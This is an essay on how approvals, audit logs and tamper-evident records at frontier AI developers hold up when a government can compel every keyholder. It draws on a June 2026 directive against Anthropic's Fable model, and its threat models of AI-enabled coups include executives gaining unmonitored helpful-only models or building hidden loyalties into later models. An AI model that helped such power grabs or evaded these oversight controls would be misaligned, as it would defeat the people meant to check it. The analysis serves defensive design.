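# What internal controls at AI developers are still worth when a government can order every keyholder to comply

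## How internal controls work and why one order can defeat them

Internal controls are a company's own rules and technical locks on who may do what with its systems. At companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, they govern who may copy a model, alter it, or use it without the usual restrictions. They are meant mainly to stop insiders from misusing the technology. A government with legal power over the company poses a different problem, because it can order everyone who must approve an action to approve it.

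Multi-person authorization requires several named people to approve a sensitive action before it goes ahead. A keyholder is a person whose approval or credential the action needs. An audit log records who did what, when and on whose approval. Some companies make the log tamper-evident, so anyone who checks it can detect a deleted or altered entry.

Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor what users do. Employees also have access to "helpful-only" versions with few such limits, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how a small group could use AI to seize power. Staff can have good reasons to want one. For example, a team cannot measure how well a model writes attack code if the model refuses to write it. Suppose a company has three keyholders, say the head of security, a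 safety researcher and a lawyer, and an engineer asks for such a version, stating a purpose and an end date. The system unlocks the model only after two of the three enter their own credentials, and the audit log stores the request, the approvals and the session. Another team later compares the session with the stated purpose.

### The insider threat

Models used inside a company may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers use, and outsiders know very little about how companies use them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, warns that this could let someone accumulate power undetected. It recommends written policies on who may use the most advanced internal models and under what conditions, with tiers of access, and two internal bodies to oversee the arrangement.

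Forethought, a research organization, looks more closely at who might abuse such access. It argues that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could let the people who control it do without everyone else's cooperation.

As models become more dangerous, companies will sensibly let fewer people use them, but the restrictions may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability. A rule meant to keep a capability away from criminals can therefore leave it with two or three people at the top. Such an executive could also instruct AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which governments and armies might later use.

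Against this, Forethought proposes rules on what AI systems may help with, and technical measures to enforce them. Companies could confine models without guardrails to interfaces that log all use, or require permission from several parties. They could allow research with both harmless and harmful uses by default, log it, and later check it against the researcher's official duties, or they could train models to decline it until several people have signed off. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more signatures and a deeper review. The security measures have to hold even against the most senior insiders.

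The proposal has technical gaps, which Forethought acknowledges. Further training can strip a model of its safeguards, and researchers routinely do such training. Approvals also slow people down, and they are easy to abolish if everyone resents them.

A larger difficulty is that those seeking power may control the state. Forethought names heads of state and military officials, along with the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. It expects that heads of state may well be able to demand access to the strongest models on national security grounds, and that employees would find it hard to stop them. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It argues that safeguards still deter opportunists, who might never plan to seize power but would take an easy opening, and that some measures cannot be undone without the consent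 of others. The first argument applies to some extent to officials as well as executives. The second helps internal controls much less, because Forethought's examples of measures that one side cannot remove alone are government oversight and contract terms between companies and governments. It describes internal company policies as easier to establish than laws and easier to remove.

### One order for every keyholder

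Multi-person authorization protects a company when keyholders decide separately. An executive who wants a secret, unrestricted run has to persuade every required keyholder, and any of them may refuse, ask awkward questions or tell the board. Each added keyholder makes the secret harder to keep, though how much harder depends on how independently they decide.

An order addressed to the company removes most of the keyholders' independence. They hold their credentials as employees, and management, once legally required to comply, will instruct them all to sign. Management can replace anyone who refuses with someone who will sign, and it can rewrite the approval rule. Going from three keyholders to ten makes little difference if all ten work for the same company and take the same legal advice. When a government is willing to use its full legal powers and penalties, approvals inside one company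 amount to something close to a single decision.

Events in June 2026 showed how quickly such a decision can come. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, had just released a model named Fable 5. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying and failing to get the company to withdraw it. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and a related model, Mythos, because of an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that a written directive followed at 5:21 p.m. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company decided it could comply only by switching the models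 off for every customer. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the restrictions roughly two weeks later and Anthropic restored access.

That directive closed access to a model, but an order to open access would be a harder test of internal controls. Shutting down a service probably takes fewer approvals than unlocking a model without safeguards, so the four and a half hours between the letter and the shutdown are a poor guide to how long an unlocking order would take. The legal mechanism is the same in both cases. The government wrote one letter to one company, and nobody needed to persuade the individual employees who carried it out.

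### Three kinds of order

Whether a control should hold depends on whether the demand is lawful. An order is lawful if the law gives the official the power to issue it and the order stays within the limits of that power. The company must obey a lawful order, and keyholders acting on its behalf have no separate right to withhold its consent. They can resign or personally decline to take part, but that is a matter of their own conscience and employment.

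An order is contested when the government claims a legal power, the company or other informed people have serious grounds to doubt that the power reaches that far, and no court has settled the question. The June directive had some of these features. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as a 2018 export control law, under which the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but an order covering every foreign national worldwide, including those living in the United States, had no precedent. Anthropic objected to the grounds and the process, but it described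 the document as a legal directive and obeyed it the same evening.

An official may make a demand without any legal authority, as when a presidential aide telephones to ask for an unrestricted model to help plan an election campaign. Multi-person authorization can work against such a demand as it does against a rogue executive, because no keyholder has a duty to sign and any of them can stop the action. Armed forces and civil services have long relied on the same kind of refusal. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024 and suggests that they probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

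A keyholder cannot tell from the form of a demand whether the official has legal power to compel compliance. An informal request, spoken or written, invokes no such power. Formal legal process is a written demand under a named legal power, such as a subpoena, a court order or a statutory directive. An official who telephones may have the authority to compel but prefer not to use it yet, and one who writes on official letterhead may have no such authority.

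A leader can also change the law so that a previously unauthorized demand becomes a lawful order. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that a head of state can carry out an "executive coup" gradually, by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists and changing the law to concentrate power in the executive. He gave Venezuela as the clearest complete example. Under such a leader, a demand that would once have been unauthorized may years later be a valid order that the courts would uphold. Its legality is then a much weaker sign that keyholders should be willing to sign.

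### Whether a company should be able to block an elected government

Many people would see a control that could stop a lawful order as a defect. This argument became prominent in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or for decisions to kill made without a human. According to Compact, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives," should decide how the military conducts itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly asked whether an elected government or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI, according to Open Forum's *Gods and demons*.

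In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with the restrictions but objects to a company setting them. He argues that a company's leaders have no constitutional mandate, that the public cannot remove them, and that a new chief executive can drop their commitments. Private limits may also weaken the political pressure on Congress to pass legal limits. Gantt is writing about contract terms, but his objection applies even more strongly to keyholders. The government can read and reject contract terms before it signs, while a veto held by a few employees would give people unknown to the public the final decision on national security. Delay can also do harm if the order concerns a real emergency.

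The US executive branch has adopted a version of this view as policy. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that directs national security agencies to ensure that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system on which US personnel depend for their missions. A keyholder veto over a model already in military service would be such a capability.

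Critics of this position accept part of it. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, agrees that elected leaders get to decide matters of national security. But he denies that democracy obliges everyone to supply whatever the government wants on the government's terms, and cites a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans favored letting AI companies restrict military use as favored letting the military use the tools however it wants. An essay in Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon* argues that a company has duties to the whole constitutional order more than to any one administration, including a duty to resist autocratic demands.

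Wiblin's reply is persuasive about bargaining, where no law compels a sale, but it does not apply to a valid order under a statute that an elected legislature passed and independent courts can review. Keyholders should sign such an order. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The case for obedience is weaker while an order's legality is in dispute, and it does not extend to orders from an official who lacks authority. It also depends on courts and elections still constraining the person who gives the order, and an executive coup removes those constraints.

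### Delay, evidence and formality

Residual value is what a control still achieves once it can no longer prevent the action. There are three candidates.

Delay is the time the approval procedure adds between the demand and the action. It helps only if someone uses it, such as lawyers who ask a court to intervene, legislators who start asking questions, or officials who reconsider. A day's delay may decide the outcome if a judge is considering an application, but it may achieve nothing if no one outside the company knows about the order.

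Internal controls leave evidence. An audit log can show which official asked for access, who approved it, who objected and what the company unlocked. But government contracts often require the company to retain no data, according to Forethought's policy proposals, so the developer may have no record of how the government used that access. The proposals call for comprehensive logging of government AI use, with the logs designated as federal records.

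Formality is the pressure a control puts on officials to use formal legal process instead of an informal request. If keyholders may sign only after receiving a written demand that names a legal power and a responsible official, someone in government has to decide which power applies and who is responsible. An official without authority may give up at that point. If the order is contested, a court can review the document. Voters and legislators can also judge even a plainly lawful order more easily when it is in writing. This answers part of Gantt's objection that voters would have learned less about their government's approach to military AI if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms. Quiet compliance with a telephone call would hide at least as much. But a written demand can still explain little. The letter of 12 June cited national security authorities but gave Anthropic no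 specific details of the concern behind it.

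## Designing approvals that still matter when every approver is bound

How much delay, evidence or formality a company's approvals produce depends on how the company designed them before an order arrived. The leading developers designed theirs mainly to prevent theft. They most want to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere and train away its safeguards.

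### What the companies say they have

In May 2025 Anthropic listed two-party authorization among its security measures for ASL-3, a set of stronger protections for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The aim was to keep non-state attackers from getting the weights. Anthropic explained in its February 2026 risk report that, under this rule, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. It did not specify whether someone needs the same approval to use a helpful-only model through an ordinary internal interface.

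OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval, detailed logging, encryption and continuous monitoring among the protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI also screens its staff and looks for unusual activity inside the company. It does not specify which attackers it expects these measures to stop.

According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's risk reports cover non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not nation-states or sophisticated insiders. The February report states this exclusion in nearly those words, and Anthropic repeated it in April in a risk update on its Mythos Preview model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, the August report kept the exclusion and stated that no frontier developer yet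 meets the higher standard.

Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders covers anyone inside the company who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. That probably includes most of the people who hold keys or could ask for them. The exclusion used to be narrower. Until May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The exclusion for states is a little narrower than Carlucci and colleagues' summary suggests. In one passage of the February report, it covers state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example by recruiting an employee, so a state campaign that hits many companies with known methods would apparently remain in scope.

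Anthropic built this control to protect its model weights from attack, not to resist legal orders. It sorts the threats to its weights into six kinds of attack, including physical attacks, compromised suppliers and compromised cloud systems, and none of the six is a government order. So by excluding nation-states, Anthropic isn't admitting that approvals would fail against an order from the US government.

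Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a stronger control. Once AI can do the work of large research teams, every frontier developer would restrict its insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to this alone. The control would also help against officials, because a minister who had privately won over the chief executive would still not have the model. But that leaves open who can change the control. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe developers' access controls in some detail but do not identify who writes the access policy. A government can have an inconvenient approval rule rewritten, so whoever has the authority to rewrite it is effectively a keyholder.

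### Why five approvers can count as one

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an order changes. Suppose five keyholders must all sign, and each would independently refuse an improper request with probability 0.2. The chance that all five sign is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one refuses and blocks the request is about 67%.

Now suppose the request arrives as an order to the company. In 95% of cases, management and the lawyers tell everyone to comply, and everyone does. In the other 5%, the keyholders still decide separately, so the chance of a refusal is 5% of 67%, or about 3%.

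The five keyholders still know what happened. If each has a 10% chance of later testifying about it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten keyholders, it is about 65%.

| Chance that at least one keyholder... | Five keyholders | Ten keyholders |
|---|---|---|
| refuses, when each decides separately | 67% | 89% |
| refuses, when the company is under an order | 3% | 4% |
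| testifies later | 41% | 65% |

When a government orders every keyholder to comply, adding keyholders barely raises the chance that someone refuses, which can never exceed 5% however many there are, but it does make it much more likely that there will be a witness. A company that expects such an order should therefore choose its approvers partly for what they will see and remember.

Few companies could require all five keyholders to sign, since someone will often be asleep or on leave. If any three signatures are enough, it takes three refusals to block a request. With the same invented numbers and no government order, the chance of that is only about 6%. All five keyholders can still be witnesses, because the system can send the order to all of them even if it unlocks the model after three signatures.

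The 41% figure assumes that the keyholders decide separately whether to talk, but whatever makes them all sign, such as a secrecy order, a generous settlement or loyalty to the company, may also keep them all quiet. If something silences all five in 80% of cases, the chance of a witness drops to about 8%. The model also leaves out the possibility that people who expect to testify may behave better at the time.

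### What bound approvers still do

Approvals are most useful when an official tries to bypass the company's management. Suppose an intelligence officer appeals to an engineer's patriotism and asks her to copy a model secretly. If copying requires a second approver, the officer must recruit another employee, or the engineer must invent a reason that a colleague will believe. Anthropic excludes state recruitment of insiders from the threats it claims to stop, and a recruited engineer with lasting access may find a way around the approval. Even so, each extra person involved raises the officer's risk of exposure.

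An approver who reads a demand may also find that it is forged or claims more authority than the law gives. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police and sent fake emergency requests. Overstated authority is harder to catch than forgery because the official and the letterhead are real. Someone has to notice, for example, that the statute cited in the letter covers records but not the use of a model.

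Approvers can hold the company to the text of a genuine order. If an order covers access to one model for 30 days, they can decline to sign a request that also switches off monitoring or includes the next model. This requires systems that can carry out an order without going beyond it. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic concluded that it had to shut out every customer. A company that can grant only full access to a model or none will have the same problem with an order for limited access.

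Finally, approvers become witnesses. Investigators may want their testimony years later, because an audit log probably won't mention the phone call that came before an approval or the threat an official made during it. An approver may also refuse to sign, out of conscience or legal doubt, though a company should not count on it.

### Missile crews and wiretaps

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the best-known control of this kind, and it shows the limits of such controls. Whenever anyone is with a weapon, at least two authorized people must be present, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures." In a Minuteman launch center, two officers check the launch message against codes and turn their keys together, and normally a second crew elsewhere must do the same. This makes it very hard for a rogue officer to fire a missile.

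The launch crew's checks do nothing to stop a president, who alone can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement. They establish that the order is authentic, but not why the president gave it or whether it is lawful. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later forced him out. Doubts about legality belong higher up the chain of command, where people have more information. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if a launch order was illegal and would look for lawful alternatives.

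The armed forces want their crews to obey quickly, and they deliberately tell them little. An AI developer that requires two keys and tells its keyholders equally little will get a control that stops rogue employees but has almost no value against the state. It can keep its keyholders informed instead, because unlocking a model rarely has to happen within minutes.

Telephone companies offer a closer precedent. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires US carriers to build networks that the police can tap. It also requires carriers to ensure that a tap inside their switching premises can be started only with lawful authorization and the "affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier," so the police cannot start one themselves. Federal rules require a record of each tap that includes its starting time, the officer who presented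 the authorization, the person who signed it and the carrier employee responsible. The employee cannot lawfully block a valid court order but does learn that it exists, and the record links it to named people at the carrier and in government.

A wiretapping case in Greece shows what can happen when nobody at the company has to act. In 2004 and early 2005, unknown intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister and several ministers. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the method in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Vodafone's Ericsson exchanges contained tapping software, but Vodafone had not installed the separate program that staff would use to authorize and log taps. The intruders planted code that started the taps directly and copied the calls to prepaid phones. No employee received an order or approved anything.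 The scheme was discovered only because the intruders' code disrupted text messages. Vodafone then removed the code, and investigators lost a chance to trace the listeners.

CALEA's rule might not have saved Vodafone, because a legal duty doesn't stop planted code from running. US carriers were under that duty in 2024, when the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that hackers linked to China had copied information about court-ordered surveillance from their networks. A requirement for human action works only if the technology offers no other way to start a tap. An AI developer therefore has to find every route to an unlocked model, including administrators' accounts and backup copies, and require the approval on all of them. Otherwise, an official who can get the model from a cloud administrator has no reason to approach the keyholders.

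### Who signs, and what they see

Keyholders should come from different parts of the company, so that one manager cannot instruct them all before anyone else hears of the demand. At least one might work outside the company, for example at an audit firm. A government can order that firm to comply too, but it then has to involve a second organization with its own lawyers and records.

A keyholder abroad looks attractive for the same reason, but could be removed in two ways. OpenAI already has an Irish subsidiary whose own board oversees its compliance with EU rules, but a parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's staff. An order like the June directive, which shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, could also remove foreign keyholders from the process just before the government demanded access.

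Legal staff should see every government demand before the system lets anyone approve it. For example, the system could keep the approval request closed until a lawyer has attached the document and recorded which legal power it invokes, who signed it and what it covers. This protects the engineers, who cannot be expected to know whether a statute applies to model weights. It also makes later accountability harder, because a company can usually keep its lawyers' advice confidential, and the person who understood the order best may be unable to talk about it. The lawyer should therefore record the facts separately from the advice.

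Keyholders need to see the order itself, the exact technical change, who will use the model and the end date. If their screen shows only a ticket marked "approved by legal," all five approvals rest on one lawyer's opinion, and the other four approvers can testify to very little. Keyholders should also be able to sign under protest and give their reasons. If the system hides each decision until everyone has answered, nobody can copy the most senior person. This will not make approvers independent when management has told them to sign, but it will show whether any of them objected.

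A secrecy order may stop a company from telling its approvers about a government demand. A company that receives a national security letter, which the FBI uses to obtain phone and internet records without a judge's approval, can be forbidden to disclose it, but may still tell its lawyer and the people it needs in order to comply. If a demand for a model came on similar terms, the company would have a reason to tell five approvers if the lock could not open without all five, but not if their approval was required only on paper.

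Classified demands are harder because the government can insist that only people with security clearances handle them. Some keyholders and at least one company lawyer should therefore hold clearances in advance. Even then, they may see only the handover of a model, not what an agency does with it afterwards. In the February risk report, Anthropic describes Claude Gov, a set of models with fewer refusals for national security work, which run on classified networks for users with clearances. The company did not monitor that use.

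Some pressure on employees will never show up in the approval process. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers report whether they train employees to recognize coercion and whether staff who think they are being targeted have a confidential channel. They also want developers to report how many people have each level of access, including access to models with reduced safety filters. These details would go to regulators in confidence, because publishing them could guide a malicious insider. But the regulator may belong to the same government as the official applying the pressure.

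### Emergency bypasses and mock orders

Every approval system needs an emergency bypass, since a model may have to be changed at night when half the keyholders can't be reached. Officials who want speed will ask to use it, and so will people with forged requests. The fake police requests that fooled Apple and Meta worked because companies answer emergency requests without a court order.

A bypass should skip only the wait, so logging should continue. Anthropic's August report shows what can happen when logging stops. According to ai.rud.is, contractors who gave feedback on the company's models worked for eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no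 worrying misuse, but it had to reconstruct what a working log would have shown immediately. In another incident, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged started agents on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learned of it from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to check.

An emergency bypass of the approvals should record its use in a log that the person using it cannot switch off, preferably a tamper-evident one. It should alert all the keyholders immediately and expire after a few hours unless they confirm it. These conditions would barely hinder the response to a real emergency, but an official who wanted the bypass to avoid witnesses would no longer have a reason to ask for it.

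Companies can test whether these controls work by sending themselves a mock order. For example, a letter could arrive late on a Friday demanding access to one named model for 30 days, with a covering email that also asks for the model's logging to be turned off. The official who signed the letter would hold a post that cannot issue such orders. The drill would show whether anyone notices that the official lacks authority, whether anyone agrees to the email's extra request, and how long the letter takes to reach a lawyer. The approvals would unlock only a dummy model, so a mistake would release nothing. The organizers should invent the agency, since faking a real one's letterhead may be a crime, and they should tell everyone about the drill soon afterwards, before a worried employee calls a reporter.

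Delaney and colleagues already recommend break-in tests in which an insider works with a foreign intelligence service. A mock order would apply the same idea to legal demands. The executives who would handle a real order should not design or grade the test. The internal auditors described in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) would suit the job. They report directly to the board and can examine access controls, logging and the power to override decisions. Gomez, Buick and colleagues expect findings about decision-making and escalation to stay valid longer than findings about technical systems. A yearly mock order may be enough for the lawyers and executives, but the bypass needs a test whenever engineers change the systems around it.

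A drill can measure whether staff read an order before complying, but it cannot reproduce the fear of prosecution or of losing a large government contract. Staff who pass may still give way to a real order, and they should if the order is valid.

### When the approvers are AI agents

All of this assumes human approvers, but companies are quickly handing security work to AI. At Anthropic, a Claude model already reviews proposed code changes alongside human reviewers. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a January 2027 goal of having central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will "soon drive most security work."

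Software approvers would do part of the job well. An AI agent can compare an order's wording with a technical request at any hour without getting tired. Forethought points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they leave records of their reasoning.

Even without a government order, though, five copies of one model with the same instructions and documents will tend to reach the same answer, so the chance that at least one refuses an improper request is closer to a single approver's 20% than to 67%. A government also no longer needs five people to comply, because it can order the company to change the agents' instructions, which may take one engineer. The chance of a human witness among the approvers falls from 41% to zero, or to 10% if one person remains. The engineer may know what happened, but only if someone explains why the change is needed.

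Forethought worries that as AI replaces officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order, and it thinks companies face a similar problem. Logs cannot fully make up for losing these people. The company owns the record of an AI agent's reasoning, and a government may be able to classify it, whereas a former employee can approach a legislator unprompted and answer questions about things nobody thought to log.

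OpenAI's monitoring still relies on people in the most serious cases. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Access compelled by a government might never trigger that alarm, because management would have authorized it and it would not look like a breach. A company that automates routine approvals should therefore require several named people to read any government demand for access and sign for it themselves.

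## Keeping records that cannot be quietly changed

The keyholders' testimony is more credible if a record made at the time supports it. But an ordinary audit log is stored on computers the company controls, and an administrator with enough access can change "refused" to "approved" years later without leaving a trace. If the log is tamper-evident, the administrator can still change it, but anyone who saved a short string of characters computed from the log on the day of the decision can detect the change.

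Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that a log's operator may be dishonest. They think it is impractical to stop such an operator from destroying or altering the records it holds, so they aim only to let others detect it.

### Chaining the entries together

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short number of fixed length, its fingerprint. The same file always has the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can find two files that share a fingerprint.

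In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint is computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it. Crosby and Wallach write this as Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ), where H is the hash function, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, Xᵢ is the new entry, and ‖ joins them end to end. The latest fingerprint therefore depends on every entry since the log began.

Suppose an agency orders a company to unlock a model, which requires approval from two of three keyholders. One refuses and the other two approve. Years later, someone changes the refusal to an approval in the record. The fingerprints in this table are invented and cut to four characters (real ones often have 64).

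| Entry | Text written on the day | Fingerprint on the day | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency's order received, 09:02 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Keyholder A approves | b05d | b05d |
| 3 | Keyholder B refuses (later changed to "approves") | 3fa8 | e912 |
| 4 | Keyholder C approves | 91c4 | 07bb |
| 5 | Model unlocked for 30 days | d26e | 5a30 |

If a forger changes only the text of entry 3, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored beside it. If the forger also recalculates the fingerprints for entries 3 to 5, the log is consistent again. But an outside auditor who wrote down the original fingerprint, d26e, at the time can recalculate the chain, get 5a30, and know that someone has changed the log.

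The auditor cannot tell from this what the original text was, or even which entry is false. With all five original fingerprints, he could see that the first mismatch is at entry 3. If Keyholder B kept an exact copy of her entry, he can put it back, recalculate, and get d26e again, which proves that her version is the original. The system should therefore send all keyholders a copy of their own entries as a receipt.

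### Why a million entries need only 20 fingerprints

To prove that an old entry belongs to a hash chain, the company has to supply a hash for every later entry. This is easy with a few thousand approvals a year, but a log of everything people do with a model is far bigger. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million entries, a proof for a randomly chosen entry would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. The same proof takes about 3 kilobytes in their own design.

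The log uses a Merkle tree. The computer takes the fingerprint of each entry, joins neighboring fingerprints in pairs, and takes the fingerprint of each pair. It repeats this pairing until one fingerprint is left, called the root, which depends on every entry in the log.

A company can prove that entry 3 belongs to an eight-entry log if the checker already has the root. The company hands over the entry and three fingerprints: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The checker combines entry 3 with each of these in turn and compares the result with the root. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more fingerprint. A log of a million entries (roughly 2^20) therefore needs about 20 fingerprints, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

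A keyholder could use such a proof to show a legislative committee that her refusal was in the log, without revealing any other entry. The company can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, with new ones added at the end. In 2009 the prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, far more than any approval system needs.

### Stopping a company from keeping two logs

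A dishonest company could keep two logs, one with the refusal for its board and one without it for a regulator. Each would have its own root and pass every internal check. The board and the regulator would discover this only if they compared roots. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that whoever runs the log publish them where everyone sees the same ones. They suggest publishing in a newspaper for a related time-stamping service. Someone also has to check the roots, because a company that knows nobody will check a particular root can safely tamper with the entries under it.

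The best-known public use of the method is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that browsers rely on to tell a genuine website from a fake. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates it never requested. Nordberg (2014) says in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that the system uses Merkle trees in the way Crosby and Wallach described. An AI developer could not publish its whole approval log, but it could publish the roots of the trees.

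Independent witnesses make a second log much harder to maintain. A witness is an outside organization that keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving proof that the new log extends the old one. Suppose a company has five witnesses and a root counts only if four of them have signed it. Two rival logs would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If three signatures were enough, one dishonest witness could make the fraud possible. However, requiring four signatures means the log stalls whenever two witnesses are unavailable.

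The witnesses never see the entries, so an audit firm, a university or even a competitor could serve as a witness. A government could order domestic witnesses to stop signing, but outsiders would notice that the signed roots had stopped appearing.

An entry is safe from rewriting only once its fingerprint has been sent outside the company. If the company sends out its root every midnight, an official who arrives at noon has twelve hours to get the morning's entries rewritten. The company should design the lock on a model to open only after the witnesses have signed a root that covers the entry recording the demand.

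### Making secret demands accountable later

Governments often have good reasons to keep a demand secret for a time, and cryptographers have looked for ways to do this without letting anyone deny the demand later. In a design by Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh, summarized in Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, an investigator cannot read a record unless the court has published a sealed version of the order for it. The sealed version hides which record the order covers from everyone except the court and the investigator. If someone challenges the order, the court can unseal it and reveal the record it covered. The summary gives no timings, but describes the protocol as "reasonably fast even for data sets of national scope."

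Under this design, the company that holds the data need not learn which record the investigator took. This protects the secrecy of an investigation, but it would be a drawback for an AI developer because it would remove the company's employees as witnesses.

The rules may be secret too. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. An agency could prove that a secret record complies with a secret rule. The design also prevents back-dating and holds the agency accountable for deletions, and it could run on the Ethereum blockchain. But the public would learn only that the agency had followed some rule, which might be very permissive.

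Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed figures on the resources such records require. Their paper, *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, is about US court orders for data held by technology companies. They wanted to prevent abuses like that of a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. In their system, a judge who signs an order also posts a commitment on a public ledger. A commitment is a digital fingerprint computed from the order and a long random string. It reveals nothing about the order, but the judge cannot later substitute a different one. The agency posts a commitment to its request, with a proof that the request matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over.

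| What the system establishes | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| The agency knows what is in its commitment and could open it later | 287-byte proof, checked in a few milliseconds |
| The agency's request names the same account as the judge's order | 287-byte proof, checked in a few milliseconds |
| The request matches one of 1,000 orders, without revealing which | 287-byte proof, checked in about a third of a second |
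| The total number of orders from 1,000 judges, without revealing any one judge's figure | Under 20 seconds of joint computation |

Making a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. Legal paperwork takes hours or days, so computing time is no obstacle.

The courts' own habits are a much bigger obstacle. Federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith called the system a "proof of concept" and hoped that administrators would adopt it, according to MIT CSAIL (2018), the computer science laboratory where much of this work was done. Eight years later, US courts still cannot rely on ordinary digital signatures. *WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues, 2026) found at least half a dozen improvised ways of putting a judge's signature on a PDF. Clerks stamp and number orders after the judge has signed them, and federal agents have filed screenshots of orders that show the agents' open browser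 tabs. A company that receives a sealed order cannot confirm it with the court, because clerks may not discuss it.

If a clerk stamps an order or an agent scans it again, the file's fingerprint changes even though the wording is the same, so the AI developer's fingerprint will often fail to match the court's copy. The developer should therefore keep the file exactly as it arrived and record the main terms separately. The prototype *WarrInt* handles this problem by checking whether the parts that matter have changed, and it detected every forgery in its tests.

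Frankle and colleagues' system also depends on safeguards that a demand for an AI model may lack. It relies on judges to post their orders, but no judge issued the directive of June 2026. An agency and a company that collude can post nothing, or post a false but consistent story. To address this, Frankle and colleagues would have a judge check the ledger when the agency presents the data as evidence in court, but an intelligence agency that gets an unrestricted model may never bring anything to court.

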